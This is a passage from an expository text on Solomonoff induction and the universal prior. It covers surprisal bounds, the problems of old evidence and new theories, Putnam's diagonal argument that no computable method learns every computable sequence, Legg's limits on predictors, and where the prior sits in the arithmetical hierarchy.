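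To test the idea, Maguire and colleagues showed 130 students two sets of five lottery entries. Each set contained one randomly generated ticket and four entries that a simple compression scheme could shorten more than the random one. Asked to rank the entries by how likely each was to be the real ticket, the students put the random one first 64% of the time for one set and 66% for the other, compared with 20% for random guessing. The experiment shows that people notice patterns and use them sensibly, but not that they do so without hypotheses, because a Bayesian who suspected that someone had composed the other four entries would rank them the same way. The researchers regard the two approaches as equivalent in the limit.

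No program can compute K, so nobody can calculate a deficiency exactly. A short description of the data proves that the deficiency is large, but failing to find one doesn't prove that it is small, because a shorter description may still exist.

### What can still surprise an agent that uses M

Dominance already limits the agent's surprisal. The blog post *Bayesian information theory* (2021) shows where the limit comes from by splitting surprisal in two. Let ξ be a mixture, and let μ be one of its hypotheses, with weight w(μ) before the data and w(μ given x) afterwards. Rearranging Bayes' rule gives

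−log₂ ξ(x) = −log₂ μ(x) + log₂ (w(μ given x) / w(μ)).

The first term on the right is the surprisal the data would have for someone who already knew that μ was true. The second is the information the data provide about whether μ is true. It can't exceed −log₂ w(μ), because no weight can rise above 1. In the earlier example of three hypotheses and the data 0000, the all-zeros hypothesis has a first term of zero. Its weight rises from 1/3 to 16/17, so the second term equals the whole surprisal of 1.50 bits. The coin hypothesis has a first term of 4 bits. Its weight falls from 1/3 to 1/17, so the second term is −2.50 bits and the total is again 1.50 bits.

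If a program of weight 2^(−k) prints the true stream, the first term is zero and the agent's total surprisal over an endless future is at most k bits. The agent can give the correct next bit a probability of 1/2 or less at most k times, and a probability of 1/1,024 or less, which adds at least ten bits of surprisal, at most k/10 times. The probabilities it gives to wrong bits sum to at most k · ln 2, or about 693 when k is 1,000, because 1 − p is never more than ln(1/p), where p is the probability given to the correct bit. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026) states this bound with an additive constant, which allows for different versions of M.

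M always gives exceptions a nonzero probability. Rathmanner and Hutter report that after n ones in a row, the probability M assigns to a 0 is 2^(−K(n)), up to a constant factor. For n around a million, K(n) is at most about 30 bits plus a constant, so the agent's surprisal at seeing a 0 after a million ones is roughly that large. The surprisal also depends on how simple n is. A 0 after exactly 1,000,000 ones is less surprising than a 0 after 982,093, because a shorter program can specify 1,000,000.

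Hutter's *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* compares Solomonoff's predictor, which must name the next bit of a partly random stream, with an informed predictor that knows the true measure. If the informed predictor makes only finitely many errors, so does Solomonoff's. Otherwise, the number of extra errors Solomonoff's predictor makes grows only about as fast as the square root of the number the informed predictor makes.

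The limit on surprise applies to whole streams and doesn't carry over to the regular part of an irregular one. Suppose a stream consists of the pairs 00 and 11 in no particular order, so that every second bit repeats the one before. Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane showed that the agent's errors on the repeated bits tend to zero. Bauwens and Kuznetsov proved that for some computable patterns, the agent's total error on the bits that the pattern fixes still has no finite bound. On certain strings of length n, the total is at least proportional to log n / (log log n)². This happens even in a list of labelled items where every label is 0. The sum of the squared errors is bounded, but Bauwens and Kuznetsov's bound for general patterns grows exponentially with the length of the program for the pattern.

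Bayesian surprise cannot exceed surprisal. Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of each hypothesis μ by μ(x)/ξ(x), which is at most 1/ξ(x) because μ(x) is at most 1. Bayesian surprise is an average of the logarithms of these factors, so it is at most −log₂ ξ(x), which is the surprisal. If a program of weight 2^(−k) generates the stream, ξ(x) is at least 2^(−k), so all the data together can move the agent's beliefs by at most k bits.

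Randomness deficiency has a limit that doesn't depend on the stream at all. The shortest program that prints x and then halts contributes to M(x), so M(x) is at least some constant c times 2^(−K(x)). Hence

−log₂ M(x) − K(x) ≤ −log₂ c for every string x.

The deficiency of a run of zeros grows by almost one bit per zero under the fair-coin model, but no string, however long, has a deficiency above the constant under M.

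*A Randomness Test Formalism for Neutral Measures and Beyond* (Canel, 2026) helps explain this result through statistical testing. A statistician tests a model by comparing it with an alternative, and rejects the model if its probability for the data becomes vanishingly small relative to the alternative's. Someone who chose the alternative after seeing the data could always reject the model, so the alternative has to come from a program chosen in advance. The best possible alternative is a weighted sum of all such alternatives, and that sum is a version of M. Testing M therefore means comparing it with itself, so the agent can never find that all its hypotheses are inadequate.

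Rathmanner and Hutter treat M(x) as approximately equal to 2^(−K(x)), but M(x) can be much larger. A short program that prints zeros forever keeps M above a fixed positive number on every string of zeros, whereas a program that halts after exactly n zeros has to specify n, which takes about log₂ n bits for most n. The argument above uses only the lower bound, that M(x) is at least 2^(−K(x)) up to a constant factor, which does hold.

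A more serious qualification is that the agent is safe from every test that an ordinary program can carry out, but could fail a test that it carries out itself. Consider a stream that always continues with the bit to which M gives the lower probability. M gives its first n bits a probability of at most 2^(−n), so the inequality implies that their complexity is at least n bits, minus a constant. No program can distinguish the stream from coin flips, and the agent's forecasts settle close to 1/2. But anyone with a table of M's values could generate the stream from a short program and see that every forecast leaned the wrong way. The ideal agent can evaluate M, so it could discover this by checking its own record. Bayes' rule would still not lead it to change its forecasts, because no hypothesis in its prior predicts the pattern.

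Levin claimed in the 1970s that some measures pass even tests that use information about the measure being tested. Gács, in *Uniform test of algorithmic randomness over a general space*, calls these measures neutral. Every stream counts as random relative to such a measure. Canel's tests receive ever better lower bounds on the measure's values instead of a complete table, and his proof that neutral measures exist uses a fixed-point theorem that provides no way to construct one. Levin also claimed that a lower semicomputable semimeasure could be neutral. Gács notes that Levin's paper contains no proofs and that he couldn't verify all of it. Under Gács's own definition of a test, no neutral measure is semicomputable.

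### Old evidence and new theories

In November 1915 Albert Einstein calculated that his general theory of relativity explained an anomaly in the orbit of Mercury. Astronomers had known about the anomaly for more than fifty years, but physicists still counted it as strong evidence for the theory. The philosopher Clark Glymour argued in *Theory and Evidence* (1980) that Bayes' rule can't account for this support. If the evidence E is already certain, P(E) is 1, so the probability of the theory given E is the same as its probability without E. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence.

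Daniel Garber replied in 1983 that Einstein had learned the logical fact that the theory entails the anomaly. Suppose a physicist gives the theory a probability of 0.1, and thinks it entails the anomaly with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false. Once a calculation shows that the entailment holds, the theory's probability rises to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.18), or about 0.31. This requires the physicist to have been unsure of the entailment beforehand, so Garber gives up logical omniscience. He treats "the theory entails the anomaly" as a separate statement whose truth the axioms of probability don't settle.

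The ideal agent doesn't have the problem of old evidence, because its prior includes every computable theory before any data arrive. Observations of Mercury would have raised the weight of relativity in the nineteenth century, before anyone had thought of the theory. Rathmanner and Hutter extend this solution to a reasoner who has considered only some of the hypotheses. The reasoner gives a new hypothesis H the weight 2^(−K(H)), then updates on all the old evidence as if H had been there from the start.

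This method also deals with theories made up to fit the evidence. Suppose the evidence is 1,000 bits with no pattern. A hypothesis that lists them gives the evidence probability 1, but it needs about 1,000 bits, so its weight is about 2^(−1,000). The fair-coin hypothesis has a much larger weight but gives the evidence a probability of 2^(−1,000), so the list has no real advantage over it. If the bits did have a pattern, and a 300-bit program produced them, that program would outweigh the list by a factor of about 2^700.

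To use the method, though, the reasoner has to know what H implies about the evidence, which Einstein had to calculate. Rathmanner and Hutter's rule gives the right weight once the calculation is done, while Garber's account describes what a person learns by doing it.

New theories are a problem even when the evidence is new. A scientist who has three theories can't assume that one of them is true. In 1970 the philosopher Abner Shimony proposed adding a catch-all hypothesis that none of the theories considered so far is true. The scientist might give each theory a probability of 0.3 and the catch-all 0.1. When someone thinks of a fourth theory, its probability comes out of the catch-all's 0.1.

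The catch-all has two weaknesses. The first is that Bayes' rule requires the probability of the data under each hypothesis, and nobody knows how probable the data would be if some unknown theory were true. The second, which the philosopher John Earman raised in *Bayes or Bust?* (1992), is that each new theory takes part of the catch-all's remaining probability. Later theories therefore start with smaller and smaller probabilities, until a new one has little chance of success however good it is.

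M doesn't need a catch-all. A theory with a 50-bit program has weight 2^(−50) whether a scientist thinks of it first or thousandth, and there is always room for it because the weights of all the hypotheses sum to at most 1. Rathmanner and Hutter conclude that the universal class "formally" solves the problem of new theories, since it already contains every reasonable hypothesis. This answers Earman's objection if we accept that only computable hypotheses are reasonable, but it doesn't help anyone think of the theories.

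### Checking models and adding new ones

Working statisticians rarely assume their hypotheses are complete. Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi, in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010), argue that Bayesian statisticians should build a model, follow its implications as far as they can, and then look for ways it fails. They think treating Bayesian inference as a way to find the probabilities of rival models has encouraged people to compare models without checking them. *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019) traces Gelman's approach to Karl Popper's view that scientists make progress by trying to refute their theories.

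Their main tool is the posterior predictive check. The statistician fits the model to the data, simulates new data sets from it, and compares them with the real one. Suppose a model treats 100 bits as independent flips of a coin with an unknown bias, and the data are 50 zeros followed by 50 ones. With a uniform prior over the bias, Bayes' rule gives a bias close to 1/2, and nothing in the calculation indicates a problem. But the simulated sequences switch between 0 and 1 about 49 times on average, while the real sequence switches once. This comparison shows the statistician that the assumption of independent flips is wrong, which no value of the bias would have revealed.

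A defender of Solomonoff induction can reply that such checks are necessary only because the list of hypotheses is too short. M already gives weight to a program that prints 50 zeros and then 50 ones, so that hypothesis would gain weight automatically. The limit on randomness deficiency supports this reply, since it shows that no ordinary program could find a pattern that M had seriously underrated. But the reply applies only to M. Someone using a smaller set of hypotheses can meet data that none of them explain, and will need some way to notice.

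Another objection is that people lack the knowledge that a complete hypothesis space requires. A person can recognise many logical relations between statements as they come up, but doesn't know all of them in advance. Suppose someone considers ten marks on a flood gauge and gives each a probability of 1/2 that the river will reach it, independently of the others. They then notice that water can't reach a higher mark without reaching the lower ones. Only 11 of the original 1,024 combinations are possible, all equally likely, and the water reaches the lowest mark in 10 of them. The probability that it reaches that mark therefore rises from 1/2 to 10/11. With 100 marks it would have risen to 100/101, even though the number of marks has no effect on the river.

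Choosing better starting probabilities would have required the person to work out the logical relations first, which takes time and effort, even if enough data about the river would correct careless ones. The ideal agent knows those relations from the start, so a theorem about how well it performs doesn't show how much of that work is worth doing for a person.

Peter Sunehag and Marcus Hutter have studied agents that don't need a complete list of hypotheses. In *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012), the agent has a finite set of deterministic hypotheses about its environment. It acts on the one that predicts the highest reward until an observation contradicts it, then chooses another from those that still fit the observations. If the set has m members and one of them is true, the agent switches hypotheses at most m − 1 times. In a 2013 paper on evolving hypothesis classes,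 Sunehag and Hutter let the set grow. The agent works with a limited number of explicit theories, and a process that generates new ones stands in for its beliefs about all the rest.

Unlike the ideal agent, an agent of this kind can discover that all its theories are wrong and then look for others. A single wrong prediction refutes a deterministic theory. Probabilistic theories rarely rule out any observation, so the agent also needs a rule for when to give up on them. A threshold for randomness deficiency, like the one Maguire and colleagues proposed, could serve as this rule if the agent estimated K with a practical compression program.

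## Why no computable agent can use the universal prior

An ideal agent can use an oracle to evaluate M, but a real agent has to calculate its forecasts with a program. No program can match M's record on computable sequences. The philosopher Hilary Putnam published the central argument in 1963, a year before Solomonoff's paper appeared, to criticize Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic.

### Carnap's inductive logic

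In *On Inductive Logic*, Carnap distinguished probability as long-run frequency from probability as a logical relation between two sentences, which he called the degree of confirmation. He wanted rules that would fix how strongly a body of evidence supports a prediction, much as deductive logic fixes what follows from a set of premises. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, he spent most of his time on this project from 1942 until his death in 1970.

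In the simplest case, each object in a series either has some property or lacks it, so a string of n bits describes the first n objects. One option is to give every string of the same length the same probability. This is the fair-coin measure, and Carnap rejected it because its forecast stays at 1/2 whatever the evidence. In 1950 he proposed dividing the probability equally among the possible numbers of 1s, and then equally among the strings with each number. For two objects, 00 and 11 get 1/3 each, while 01 and 10 get 1/6 each. After a single 1, the probability of another is then (1/3)/(1/3 + 1/6), or 2/3. After n bits, the probability that the next bit is 1 is

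(ones + 1)/(n + 2).

This formula is Laplace's rule of succession. Sterkenburg explains that it appealed to Carnap because symmetries in the language are enough to produce a method that learns. In 1952 Carnap generalized the rule to a family, (ones + λ/2)/(n + λ), in which a larger λ makes the forecasts respond more slowly to the data.

### Putnam's two conditions

Putnam thought that scientists would eventually notice any computable pattern in their data, so a formal method that models their reasoning should detect it too. He required that on every computable sequence, the probability the method assigns to the actual next bit must approach 1. He also required the method to be computable, at least in a weak sense, because otherwise it would be "of no use to anybody".

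No method can both be computable and make forecasts that approach certainty on every computable sequence. If a program computes a method's forecasts, we can use it to write another program that generates a sequence of bits. At each step, this second program calculates the probability that the method gives to a 1 after the bits so far. It writes 1 if that probability is below 1/2, and 0 otherwise. The resulting sequence, called the diagonal sequence, is computable because a program generates it. But the method never gives the sequence's next bit a probability above 1/2, so its forecasts never approach certainty.

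A program can compute a real-valued forecast only to a stated precision, so if the forecast is exactly 1/2, better and better estimates may never settle whether it is below 1/2. It is enough to calculate the forecast for a 1 to within 0.05, then write 1 if the estimate is below 0.5 and 0 if it isn't. The method's true probability for the chosen bit is then at most 0.55, which is below 0.6, so the bit's surprisal is more than 0.73 bits at every step and the total grows without limit.

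The rule of succession gives exact fractions, so it doesn't need this precaution. Its first forecast for a 1 is 1/2, and the tie produces a 0. The forecast then falls to 1/3, which produces a 1, and the bits keep alternating.

| Bits so far | Forecast for a 1 | Next bit | Rule's probability for the whole string |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/6 |
| 01 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/12 |
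| 010 | 2/5 | 1 | 1/30 |
| 0101 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/60 |
| 01010 | 3/7 | 1 | 1/140 |
| 010101 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/280 |
| 0101010 | 4/9 | 1 | 1/630 |

A fair coin would give the same eight bits a probability of 1/256, so in this case not learning at all works better. After 1,000 bits, the rule's total surprisal is about 1,005 bits, compared with 1,000 for the coin. The rule misses the pattern because it uses only the number of 1s and ignores their order. Every method in Carnap's family with a finite, positive λ also does worse than the coin on this sequence.

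We could try to repair the rule of succession by mixing it, with equal weights of 1/2, with the hypothesis it missed, that the bits alternate, starting with 0. This mixture soon learns 01010101..., but it is also computable, so it has a diagonal sequence of its own. Its first forecast for a 1 is 1/4, so the sequence starts with a 1, which refutes the alternating hypothesis. The mixture then makes the same forecasts as the rule, and the sequence continues 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. A program that made such repairs automatically would have a diagonal sequence too.

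Putnam's original proof used a weaker condition than full computability. He assumed only that, after any data, we can calculate some number of further 1s that would raise the method's forecast for a 1 above 1/2. We can then write that many 1s followed by a 0, calculate a new number, and repeat. The resulting sequence is computable, but the method gives each of its infinitely many 0s a probability below 1/2.

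This version also shows that no program can calculate, for all data, how many 1s must follow the data to bring M's forecast for another 1 above 1/2. A long enough run of 1s always will, because the data followed by endless 1s form a computable sequence. But if a program could calculate the length needed, M would fail on some computable sequence.

### Carnap's replies and Putnam's alternative

Carnap thought Putnam had asked for too much. As Sterkenburg recounts, Carnap had already written that degrees of confirmation are not computable in general, and hoped only that they would be computable in restricted cases. He also said that Putnam's argument did not apply to his own published systems, because they did not assume any order among the objects.

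For a future system with ordered objects, Carnap would have considered only laws of finite span, in which each bit depends on a fixed number of bits just before it. This excludes Putnam's example, a sequence in which the red objects are those at prime-numbered positions. Carnap said that no physicist would take such a law seriously, while Putnam insisted that existing scientific methods could establish it. The rule of succession could not, because it uses only the proportion of red objects so far. There are 25 primes up to 100, so after 100 objects it gives a probability of 26/102, or about 1/4, that the next is red, although 101 is prime.

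Limiting the laws to those of finite span avoids Putnam's proof. A program can list all the deterministic laws of finite span, so a computable mixture can learn every one of them, and the mixture's diagonal sequence follows none of them. But the rule of succession fails even by this standard, because it never learns the sequence 01010101..., which follows the finite-span law that each bit is the opposite of the one before.

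Putnam proposed that scientists keep a list of the hypotheses people have suggested and use the first one that still fits the data. If the true hypothesis is computable and someone suggests it, the data eventually eliminate every false hypothesis ahead of it on the list, and scientists use it from then on. Putnam thought this reflected how much science depends on theories. He objected to the idea that a rule could go straight from observations to the best predictions. Such a rule would make possible what he called a "cleverest possible learning machine".

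Putnam's method succeeds only because its hypotheses come from outside it. If a program generated the hypotheses, and each one always gave a prediction, the whole method would be computable, and its diagonal sequence would follow a hypothesis that the program never generates. A Bayesian could also wait for people to suggest hypotheses and give each new one some positive weight, so Putnam's method has no advantage here.

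### Why M and simpler mixtures are uncomputable

M's forecasts approach certainty on every computable sequence, so Putnam's argument implies that no program can compute them. Because M gives every string a positive probability, a program that computed M could also compute the forecast M(x1)/M(x) to any precision, so no program can compute M either. The argument applies to every universal machine and to the normalised version of M. Neth concludes that no scientist or AI system could actually make predictions with this prior.

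Suppose a computable method has a 1,000-bit program. A program for its diagonal sequence needs only a few more instructions, which are the same for every method, so M's total surprisal on the infinite sequence is at most 1,000 bits plus a constant. The method's surprisal exceeds 7,300 bits after 10,000 steps and continues to grow.

Solomonoff's simpler mixture over only the computable measures also learns every computable sequence, so it is uncomputable for the same reason.

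The computable measures are countable, because each one has a program and we can number all programs. A numbered list of the measures therefore exists, but no program can print it.

To see why, suppose a program could print the list. We could then give the measures weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and compute the mixture. We could find its value for a string to within 2^(−10) by calculating the values of the first 11 measures to within 2^(−11) and ignoring the rest, whose weights add up to 2^(−11). This mixture would be computable and would learn every computable sequence, which is impossible by Putnam's argument.

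An agent also can't go through all programs and remove the ones that don't compute a measure. A program might halt on the first million strings and then run forever on the next, so no finite number of checks can show that it computes a measure.

*On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models* (Legg, Poland and Zeugmann, 2008) notes that a program can still approximate the universal mixture from below. But a learner that follows a fixed rule for when to stop improving an estimate and make a forecast is computable, so there is a diagonal sequence on which its forecasts fail.

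Computable learners of every kind face this limit, so it does not result from using Bayes' rule. Belot reports in *Mechanical Turkeys* that if some computable learner can extrapolate a class of sequences, a computable Bayesian can too.

### Calibration and the weather

Statisticians had a similar debate about weather forecasts. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when they forecast a 70% chance of rain, and likewise for other percentages. In 1982 Philip Dawid showed that a coherent Bayesian must be certain of being calibrated in the long run. Oakes (1985) proved in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that no prior can guarantee calibration for every possible sequence of weather.

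A construction like Putnam's can make any forecaster fail. Suppose that it rains on every day when the forecaster gives a chance of rain below 1/2, and on no other day. At least one of these two groups of days is infinite, and every forecast in it is wrong by at least 1/2. Dawid made the same general point in a published comment on Oakes's paper. Legg's summary, in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, is that every statistical forecasting system is uncalibrated on some sequences.

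Dawid's theorem and Oakes's are compatible because the forecaster's prior gives this perverse weather a probability of zero. The forecaster can therefore be certain of being calibrated and still be wrong. Similarly, a computable Bayesian gives the first n bits of its diagonal sequence a probability of less than 0.6^n. This shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the Bayesian is certain that it will never encounter the full sequence, but that certainty comes from its prior and is not evidence about the world.

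In another paper from 1985, Dawid considered only computable forecasts and computable tests of them. The statistician Mark Schervish responded that, as far as he knew, nature is not "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians are". Sterkenburg takes this as a reason to judge a method against other computable methods instead of against nature. A mixture over all computable measures does well by that standard, but we can't use it because it is not itself computable.

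The perverse weather in Oakes's result exists for any forecaster, even one with an oracle, so the result does not depend on computability. M also fails on the stream described earlier, where each bit is the one to which M gives the lower probability, but that stream is uncomputable. Putnam's argument shows that for every computable method, there is a computable sequence that defeats it.

### How complex a good predictor has to be

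A program that can't learn every computable sequence might still learn all the simple ones. In 2006 Legg showed how complex such a program has to be. He considered predictors that name the next bit and have unlimited time and memory. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making errors on it. Complexity here is Kolmogorov complexity, which for a predictor means the length of the shortest program that makes the same predictions.

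Suppose a predictor learns every sequence of complexity at most n bits. It never learns its own diagonal sequence, so the complexity of that sequence is greater than n. A program for the diagonal sequence is at most a constant c bits longer than the predictor, so the predictor's complexity is greater than n − c.

Legg also showed that a predictor of about this size is enough. Some number h of the programs with at most n bits print endless sequences. A predictor with h built in can run all the programs of up to n bits in parallel, wait until h of them have printed at least one more bit than it has observed, and predict the next bit from one whose output matches the data. The other programs eventually stop printing, and the data rule out the endless programs that print a different sequence, so after some point the predictor makes no more errors.

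Including h takes about n + 2 log₂ n bits. For n = 10,000, the shortest predictor of this kind is therefore about 10,000 bits long, to within a few dozen bits and a constant. No program can calculate h for every n. If one could, a predictor would only need to contain n, which takes about log₂ n bits, and this would contradict the lower limit.

A simple predictor can still learn some extremely complex sequences. For example, one that always predicts 0 learns every sequence that eventually becomes all 0s, however long and irregular its beginning.

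Legg proved that for each n, there is a computable sequence that no predictor shorter than n bits can learn, although a program only slightly longer than n bits prints it. His proof uses a master predictor that always copies the short predictor with the fewest errors so far. Each bit of the sequence is the opposite of the master's prediction, so the short predictor being copied is wrong at every step. Since that is always the one with the fewest errors, the number of errors made by every short predictor grows without limit. For example, suppose there are just two short predictors, one that always predicts 0 and one that always predicts 1. If the master starts by copying the first, the sequence is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, and each short predictor is wrong half the time.

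These hard sequences take so long to compute that computing them is practically impossible. Legg showed that one fixed, short predictor learns every sequence for which some program prints the nth bit within 2^n steps for all large enough n, so only sequences that take longer can defeat it. A similar predictor exists for any other computable time limit, however fast it grows.

Legg also found a limit on what we can prove about predictors. For any formal system of mathematics and all sufficiently large n, there are predictors that learn every sequence with a complexity of at most n, but the system cannot prove this of any particular predictor. If it could, a short program could search through the system's proofs until it found such a proof, then output the predictor. The program would need to contain only a description of the system and the number n, which takes a constant number of bits plus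 about log₂ n. But the predictor must have a complexity of about n, so when n is large, a program this short cannot output it.

Legg estimates that the limit on n is around 1,000 for reasonable choices of formal system and universal machine. He states the theorem for any consistent system, but the proof needs the stronger assumption that the system proves only true statements of this kind. A consistent system might prove a false claim about a predictor, and the search could then output a predictor that is too simple.

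Legg concludes that at some point, developing very general predictors has to become mainly experimental. This goes somewhat further than his theorem, which concerns predictors that learn every sequence up to a given complexity. We can still prove that a predictor learns a narrower class of sequences, as Legg did for those that a program can compute within a time limit.

### Completeness and what the argument proves

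Solomonoff accepted that his method was uncomputable and argued that this was unavoidable. He called an induction method complete if it would eventually discover any regularity that a program can describe. No computable method can be complete, because there will always be some regularity that it never finds, however much data it receives. On this view, redefining the prior to make it computable would also make it miss some regularities.

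Putnam's theorem supports this reply but doesn't determine which condition to give up. Solomonoff gave up computability and kept a formal method that learns every computable pattern. Sterkenburg thinks that if a prediction method has to be computable, we should conclude that no universal method exists. They agree about the mathematics. Whether M is still a useful standard for computable methods to approximate is a separate question.

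Putnam's argument proves that for every computable method, there is a computable sequence that the method fails to learn. No single computable sequence defeats every method, because any computable sequence has a program that prints it, which we can use to predict it perfectly.

The argument also doesn't show that a method will ever encounter a sequence that defeats it. The diagonal sequence depends on the method's forecasts, so whatever produces it has to match the method's calculations at every step and then choose the bit to which the method assigns the lower probability. There is no reason to think that a comet's orbit depends on an astronomer's software like this. But in a game where an opponent wins by choosing the bit a program doesn't predict, an opponent with a copy of the program can win every round if the program uses no randomness.

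## How far from computable the universal prior is

No program can compute M, but some uncomputable quantities are harder to approximate than others. A program can produce estimates of M(x) that never decrease and that converge to the true value. Estimates of a forecast based on M also converge to the true value, but they can fall as well as rise. For one close variant of M, no program can produce estimates that converge to the true value.

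### Approaching M from below

The procedure for approximating M(x) from below alternates among all programs, running each for longer and longer, and adds up the weights of the minimal programs that have printed x so far. It must alternate because if it waited for each program to print x before starting the next, it would get stuck on the first one that never does.

Suppose that after 1,000 steps, minimal programs of 6 and 9 bits have printed x. The total is 2^(−6) + 2^(−9), or about 0.018. After a million steps, a 7-bit program also prints x, and the total rises to about 0.025. Meanwhile, a 3-bit program has been running from the start without printing anything. If it eventually prints x, it will add 0.125 and make the total about six times as large. If it runs forever without printing anything, it will add nothing, but no amount of waiting can confirm that it will never print x.

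A genuine probability measure avoids this problem because the probabilities of all strings of the same length add up to 1, so lower bounds on some of them give upper bounds on the rest. If the first bit is 0 with probability at least 0.58 and 1 with probability at least 0.41, then the probability of a 0 is between 0.58 and 0.59. As the lower bounds rise, the gap between the upper and lower bounds closes, so every lower semicomputable measure is computable.

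M is only a semimeasure, so the running totals for a first bit of 0 and a first bit of 1 always add up to less than 1. If the totals so far are 0.4 for a 0 and 0.3 for a 1, the remaining 0.3 belongs to programs that have printed nothing yet. Some of them may print a 0, some a 1 and some nothing, so M's probability of a 0 could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.7.

Also, no program can calculate, for every string and every precision, a sufficient number of steps to wait. If one could, we could run the procedure for that many steps and so compute M, which Putnam's argument rules out.

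### Why forecasts are harder than probabilities

A forecaster needs the ratio M(x1)/M(x), and the estimates of both the numerator and the denominator rise as the procedure runs. Finding a new program whose output begins with x1 raises the estimated ratio. Finding one that prints x and then 0, or x and then nothing, raises only the denominator, so the estimated ratio falls.

Rescaling the forecasts to add up to 1 does not help, because the forecaster can never rule out another swing in the rescaled probabilities. Suppose the estimates are 0.010 for M(x0) and 0.002 for M(x1), which give 0 a normalised probability of 0.010/0.012, or 0.83. If some slow programs then print x1 and add 0.05 to its total, the probability of a 0 falls to 0.010/0.062, or 0.16. If slower programs still add 0.03 to the total for x0, the probability rises to 0.43.

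The estimates do settle eventually. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2017) gives a short proof. Small errors in the two parts of a ratio cause only a small error in the ratio, as long as the denominator isn't zero. M(x) is never zero, but it is often tiny, so the estimates have to be very precise. Suppose M(x) is 0.010 and M(x1) is 0.008, so the true forecast is 0.80. If each estimate can fall short by up to 0.001, the calculated forecast can range from 0.70 to 0.89. For a string with a probability of one in a million, an error of 0.001 would make the estimates useless.

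M's forecasts are therefore limit-computable. A program can approximate a computable number to any precision we choose in advance, but a limit-computable one only to "arbitrary but unknown precision" (*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, 2025).

### The arithmetical hierarchy

Logicians use the arithmetical hierarchy to compare uncomputable problems. It sorts yes-or-no questions by how "there is" and "for every" alternate when we spell them out. Program n halts on input n if there is a step by which it has stopped. It halts on every input if for every input there is such a step, and the added "for every" makes this question harder.

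| Class | Example | What an ordinary program can do |
|---|---|---|
| Δ1 | Is n a prime number? | Always give the right answer |
| Σ1 | Does program n halt on input n? | Confirm every yes |
| Π1 | Does program n run forever on input n? | Confirm every no |
| Δ2 | Does program m halt while program n runs forever? | Make guesses that eventually settle on the right answer |
| Σ2 | Does program n halt on only finitely many inputs? | None of these in general |
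| Π2 | Does program n halt on every input? | None of these in general |

For the Δ2 example, a program can start by guessing no, change to yes if program m halts, and change back to no if program n halts. It changes its guess at most twice, but it may never be able to confirm that a yes is final. With a halting oracle, an agent could answer every Δ2 question outright and confirm every yes to a Σ2 question. Likewise, the class Δ3 contains the questions on which such an agent can make guesses that eventually settle on the correct answer.

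Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, use the hierarchy to measure how uncomputable M is. They place a function in the hierarchy by asking whether its value exceeds a given fraction q, and they treat a prior's probabilities for whole strings separately from its forecasts.

| Prior | Probability of a string | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| M | Σ1, not Δ1 | Δ2, not Σ1 or Π1 |
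| Normalised M | Δ2, not Σ1 or Π1 | Δ2, not Σ1 or Π1 |
| Measure mixture | Π2, not Δ2 | Δ3, not Σ2 or Π2 |
| Normalised measure mixture | Δ3, not Σ2 or Π2 | Δ3, not Σ2 or Π2 |

M(x) is in Σ1 because the running total will pass q if M(x) exceeds q. M's forecast for a 1 exceeds q if there is a stage at which the estimate of M(x1) is greater than q times every later estimate of M(x) by some fixed margin. This condition has a "there is" followed by a "for every", and so does the condition for forecasts below q, so the forecasts are in Δ2.

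Normalised M is a probability measure, so if a program could approximate it from below, the lower bounds would also give upper bounds. Normalised M would then be computable, which Putnam's argument rules out.

The measure mixture is M without the contributions of programs that print only finitely many bits. In symbols, its value for x is

lim Σ M(xy), where y runs over all strings of n bits and n grows without limit.

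As n grows, programs that stop printing drop out of the sum. The limit differs from Solomonoff's mixture over the computable measures, because a machine that sometimes stalls still contributes the part of its output that goes on forever. The sums fall as n grows, but a program can approach each one only from below. To show that the limit is above q, we would have to find, for every n, a stage at which the estimate of the sum is above q.

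Leike and Hutter prove that this difficulty is real by constructing a universal machine for which it occurs. In a simple version of their proof, program p(n) prints n + 1 ones and a zero. It then runs program n on one input after another, printing another zero each time program n halts. Its output is infinite exactly when program n halts on every input. The new machine runs p(n) when given the (n + 2)-bit program consisting of n + 1 ones followed by a zero. If its program starts with 00, it runs an ordinary universal machine on the remaining bits. If its program starts with 01, it does the same but swaps every 0 and 1 in the output.

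Because of this symmetry, the ordinary programs contribute equally to the string of n + 1 ones followed by a zero and the string of n + 1 zeros followed by a one. The measure mixture therefore gives the first string a probability 2^(−n−2) higher than the second if program n halts on every input, and the same probability if it doesn't. A program whose estimates converged to the mixture could be used to decide in the limit whether program n halts on every input, which no program can do because the question is not in Δ2.

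Leike and Hutter prove the lower bounds for the measure mixture only for specially built universal machines like this one. On these machines, dropping the programs with finite output is the tidier repair of M, but it gives a prior that no program can approach even in the limit. Rescaling M one step at a time keeps it limit-computable. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, add that there does not seem to be a canonical way to redistribute M's missing probability, let alone one that is lower semicomputable.

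### Why no program can approach the forecasts from below

Leike and Hutter were the first to prove that M's forecasts are not lower semicomputable. They used a stream made of the pairs 00 and 11 on which M's raw forecast for the repeated bit keeps falling short of 1 by at least a fixed amount. (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane's result that errors on repeated bits vanish is for normalised M.) If M's forecasts were lower semicomputable, we could build a lower semicomputable semimeasure that used M's forecast for the first bit of each pair and predicted the second with certainty. M would dominate this semimeasure, so M's total surprisal on the repeated bits would be finite, but on this stream it is infinite.

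Sterkenburg found a simpler proof, which resembles Putnam's original argument. Suppose a program could approach each of M's forecasts from below. Whenever a forecast was above 1/2, the program's estimate would eventually pass 1/2 and confirm it. We could then generate a sequence as follows:

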